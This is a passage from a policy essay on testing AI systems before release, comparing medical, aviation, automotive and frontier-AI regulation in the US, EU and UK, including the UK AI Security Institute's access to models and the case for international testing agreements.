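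According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the tool in 2022, making it less reliant on doctors' antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then showed how much the original version had relied on doctors' suspicions. That version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

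Hospitals' own checks are still patchy. Nong and colleagues (2025), using a 2023 survey, found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by late 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, including 109 times for wrong measurements or diagnoses. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's decision, and they mostly affected devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or patient data.

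The study can't establish that validation would have prevented the recalls, because companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. They may have been less careful under pressure from investors, or they may have had more customers to notice faults. A recall also doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, and a faulty device that nobody checks will never be recalled. The timing of the recalls is more useful, because so many faults appeared within a year of ordinary use that a supervised trial of a few months would probably have caught some of them.

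### What patients lose while a good tool waits

The MASAI randomised trial in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

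At that rate, a programme that screens a million women a year and delays the change by a year would leave about 1,400 cancers undetected at that year's screening. That figure overstates the loss, since some of those cancers would be found at the next screening and others would never have caused harm. The rate of cancers found between screenings is a better measure, because these are often dangerous cancers that radiologists missed. In the trial's final results, published in the *Lancet* in January 2026, that rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The AI group did no worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was not designed to show whether AI screening reduces deaths.

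The trial began in April 2021 and produced its first safety results in 2023 and its final results in 2026. A health service that waited for the final results would have started more than two years later than one that began a monitored rollout after the first. German screening centres were using AI before the final results came out. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at these centres and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

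The benefit may be larger where doctors are scarce. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, where some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers, some of whom worked for OpenAI, estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better, so the study does not yet show that the tool improves health.

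Even for sepsis, a better tool may have saved lives while Epic's was failing. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a system called TREWS in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before treatment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study compared prompt and slow responses to the same tool, and clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who are easiest to help. Only a trial that withheld the alerts from some patients at random could rule that out.

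### What drug approvals add

Research on medicines has gone further and measured the harm from both haste and delay in years of life. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Using assumptions that exaggerated the harm, they estimated that patients lost no more than 56,000 years of life to drugs approved under the scheme and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

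Their method leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, and it depends on knowing how long reviews took before the fees. AI tools have no comparable history, and many were never reviewed.

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, a difference that the total does not show. Both findings can be true, because extra reviewers shortened the wait without reducing the evidence examined, while a deadline may have led some reviewers to decide before they had finished examining it.

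## What the law requires before release, and whether it can be enforced

Few AI-enabled systems face a rule as strict as the one for new drugs, which the FDA must approve before sale. Some laws let a company certify its own product against an official standard. Others only require a company to publish or report its safety work, and it can still release what it likes. All of these laws may require a company to act before release, but only an approval rule lets someone outside the company refuse the release.

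### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

An airliner needs a type certificate. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration agree at the start which rules apply to the design and how the company will show that the design meets each one. Analysis, ground tests and flight tests follow, and the agency says certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. The agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff, as it did with the 737 MAX, but no airline can carry passengers in the plane until the agency has certified it.

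The FDA asks much less of most medical devices than of drugs. Under its 510(k) route, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often without a trial on patients. Only makers of the riskiest devices have to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Nearly all AI-enabled devices have taken the 510(k) route, which helps explain why so many reached the market without clinical validation. The comparison can also drift, because the older device may itself have been cleared for its similarity to an even older one.

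Device law addresses one of Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approving AI, that the product keeps changing. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The supplier of a triage tool could get permission to retrain it every three months, provided each version passed a specified test on specified data. But in 2016, Congress exempted certain programs that advise clinicians from FDA review, on condition that the clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves, which should be hard with an opaque model.

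American car makers certify their own cars. The federal regulator, NHTSA, publishes standards, the maker declares that its cars comply, and the agency later buys some to check. These standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls can meet all of them without any federal official having judged whether it can recognise a pedestrian. States can fill part of the gap, as California does with its driverless permits.

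In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, and approval in one member state is valid in all of them. Volkswagen's diesels, which were rigged to cheat emissions tests, had passed this check. The EU later gave the European Commission the power to test cars itself and to fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

Britain has gone furthest in writing an approval rule for self-driving software. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car needs government authorisation, and the safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". That is a stricter comparison than the average driver, whom Koopman thought too easy to beat. A company commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies relevant safety information, which would probably cover what Cruise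 did in San Francisco. Ministers have been aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists some of these high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs, decides who gets a loan or helps control a surgical robot. The law also classes emergency triage as high-risk. Before selling a triage tool in Europe, its supplier will need to complete a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements.

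The supplier has to set up a quality system for designing, testing and updating the tool. It then compiles a technical file with a risk analysis, a description of the training data, accuracy test results, and an explanation of how a nurse can understand and overrule the tool. The supplier checks the file against the Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. For most of the uses the Act lists, the supplier certifies its own tool, and nobody outside the company has to look at the file before release. The authorities can later order the product off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

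Outside checks apply to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need them, such as many medical devices. A triage tool may well be one of these. The checker is a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays it, much as the Gujarati factories chose and paid their auditors. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

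The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

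The gap matters because the Act demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Without a standard, the triage supplier has to decide what is appropriate, and an inspector who disagrees has little basis for objecting. Postponement was therefore reasonable, but it probably also exempts more systems. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the amendment, but thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay merely gives Brussels more time.

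The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw it afterwards. The Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice, but the European Parliament's researchers note that developers who follow the code are not presumed to comply with the Act.

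### Frontier models in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up government tests of how well advanced models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to its first "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials finished the testing framework by their August deadline, but they can only invite developers to take part (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The order gives them no power to block a release, whatever the test results.

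The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and suggests adding reviews by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. This would make errors less likely, but it would do little for the public, who still could not read the classified tests.

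The government has other ways to put pressure on developers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A developer that turns down a voluntary test may reasonably wonder how the government will respond. Conner's phrase "de facto licensing" is therefore understandable, but a licensing law would have published criteria and a way to appeal.

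State laws are binding but require less. Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

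In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so California lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose what they are doing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not think the law is sufficient, and want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure it is told about serious incidents.

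New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.01% of it for a first violation, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%, or $300 million.

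Illinois's law, also due to start in 2027, adds a requirement that large frontier developers have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company ignored its own framework. But because the audits are annual and not tied to releases, a developer may release several models between audits.

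| Rule | What has to happen before release | Who judges | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The agency certifies the type | The agency, partly through the maker's staff | Approval |
| US medical devices | The FDA clears or approves the device, unless it is exempt | The FDA | Approval |
| US cars | The maker certifies its own cars | The maker | Self-certification |
| EU cars | A national authority approves the type | The authority | Approval |
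| UK self-driving cars | The government authorises the car | The government | Approval |
| EU high-risk AI, from December 2027 | The company completes a conformity assessment | Usually the company, sometimes a notified body | Mostly self-certification |
| EU general-purpose models | The developer documents the model, and tests it if it is among the most capable | The developer | Duties without approval |
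| Executive Order 14409 | The developer may give the government up to 30 days' access | The National Security Agency | Voluntary testing |
| California and New York | The developer publishes its safety framework | The developer | Disclosure |
| Illinois | The developer publishes its safety framework, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer and its auditor | Disclosure and audit |

A hospital tool may need approval that a frontier model does not, even though the frontier model could do more harm in the worst case. This is because legislators know how to describe a triage tool that works, but nobody has yet written a comparable description for a general-purpose model.

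### Who would do the testing

An approval rule for frontier models would need a body able to examine them, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few that regularly does. On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent testing before release to become normal, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with the institute's £80 million.

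The ratio makes the shortage of money look worse than it is, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level costs $1 million or more, so £80 million could pay for dozens. Specialists are much scarcer than money. The institute competes with developers and private evaluators for some of the same few hundred people, and several of its staff have reportedly taken time off with stress.

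Time for testing is also short. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and lend each one to the institute for 30 days. The institute would have one or two of those 20 models to test on an average day. If each examination took three months, as a more thorough audit might, it would have about five. That seems feasible for a well-staffed institute, but developers would have to wait three months to release models that their rivals may match in six.

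Safety tests become too easy as models improve. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) reports that two OpenAI tools beat the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. Once a model passes the hardest test, evaluators know that it is dangerous but not how dangerous, and they have to build a harder test before they can measure the next model.

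None of this helps if the institute can't get the model. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let Washington test new models before sharing them with the British institute. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, City AM, 2026) reports that Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only American organisations would have access at first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

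The Trump administration soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in October by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had lost its early look at an important model because of a decision Britain had no part in, and the reversal gave it no legal right to see the next one early.

A committee of British MPs addressed this weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published in November. The committee praises the institute's work but notes that the institute is not a regulator. If the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing obliges the developer to act. The committee found ten gaps in British law, including no right to examine models, no independent check on safety claims, and no power to halt deployment. It wants an international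 agreement as well as legislation to fill these gaps.

### The British government's objection

In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so a British law would depend on their agreeing to follow it. If they withheld their models, Britain would have "lost access to the frontier models", including those it needs to defend its own computers, while attackers elsewhere could still use them. Constantin also reports officials' fear that the institute could lose its voluntary early access if a new regulator were created.

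This is a serious argument, but it assumes that companies would leave a rich market to avoid a test. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in Britain, the tests cost it $5 million, and the delays cost it a tenth of its British revenue. That last figure is probably too high, since most customers would keep paying for the previous model while they waited. Complying would then cost $205 million, about a tenth of the revenue the developer would lose by leaving. It might still leave if it feared that twenty other countries would each demand a different test. Aviation regulators reduce that problem by accepting much of one another's work.

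Developers have complied with a single country's demands before. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. Those changes cost OpenAI little, and Italy was applying a law that the whole EU shares, so the case does not prove that a developer would accept an expensive safety requirement from Britain alone. A developer facing such a requirement is more likely to delay its release than to leave the market. Meta, for example, launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States because of European rules.

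The September episode weakens Reynolds's argument because avoiding legislation did not protect the institute's access. Washington could still ask for that access to stop. But the episode also supports the argument, since an American company caught between a British duty and an American request would probably obey the government that can do it more harm. Both a British law and the present voluntary arrangement would work much better with Washington's consent.

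### What one country can keep out

Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries have long done this with foreign products. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety evidence until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where it had reached patients only in trials and as samples. National regulators can also act before a product's home country does, as China and the EU did when they grounded the 737 MAX.

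Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules are largely about political content, so they are a poor guide to what a safety test should contain. But they show that a country competing in AI can make developers wait for official clearance, and Chinese companies have still produced the best open-weight models.

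Thalidomide could hurt only people who took it, or their children, so keeping it out of American pharmacies protected Americans. Likewise, a robotaxi or a triage tool can hurt people only where somebody uses it. A country can sensibly require assurance for these products whatever its neighbours do. But a criminal abroad can use a frontier model to attack a British hospital even if no British company is allowed to buy the model. A British test helps prevent such attacks only if it leads the developer to change the model it releases to the rest of the world.

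A national law that requires testing before release might improve safety abroad if the test exposed a fault. Developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, and a developer that had to correct a dangerous weakness for British customers would have little reason to leave it in the American version. A rule that only delayed release in Britain would not protect anyone from attacks launched elsewhere. A national law is therefore more likely to improve safety abroad if it requires developers to fix faults than if it only delays release.

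Testing before release is hardest to enforce for models whose weights are published. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quotes Metreweli's warning that "Released models cannot be recalled". Metreweli wanted independent testing to cover these models too, but Britain cannot make a Chinese developer submit a model for testing, and anyone can download the model once it is released. Parliament could instead place the duty on British buyers. A hospital, for example, would need evidence about a model before using it on patients, wherever the model came from. This would protect the patients but would not stop people from downloading the model to commit crimes.

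Reynolds also points out that much of the contest is between the United States and China, which raises a problem British law can't solve. Suppose that when either country tests its models, both gain 2 from the harm prevented, because some of the harm would cross borders. A country that tests loses 1 in delayed benefits, and another 3 in lost ground if the other doesn't test. If neither tests, both get 0. If both test, each gains 2 twice and loses 1, for a total of 3. But a country that tests alone gets −2, so neither will want to go first.

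Whether an agreement would last depends on what a country gains by secretly skipping its own tests. It would still get 2 from the other country's testing, plus whatever the extra lead was worth. If the lead was worth less than 1, the country would do better to test as promised, and each side would mainly need reassurance that the other was testing too. If the lead was worth more than 1, each would be tempted to cheat, and the agreement would need inspections and penalties. Officials who expect AI to decide which country is more powerful will put a very high value on even a short lead, which makes this argument hard to settle with evidence about safety.

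Lin (2026) reports in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* that Metreweli asked developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to open their models to independent testers, and wanted crisis hotlines with China. The British government hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has not ruled out introducing protections at home before the talks finish.
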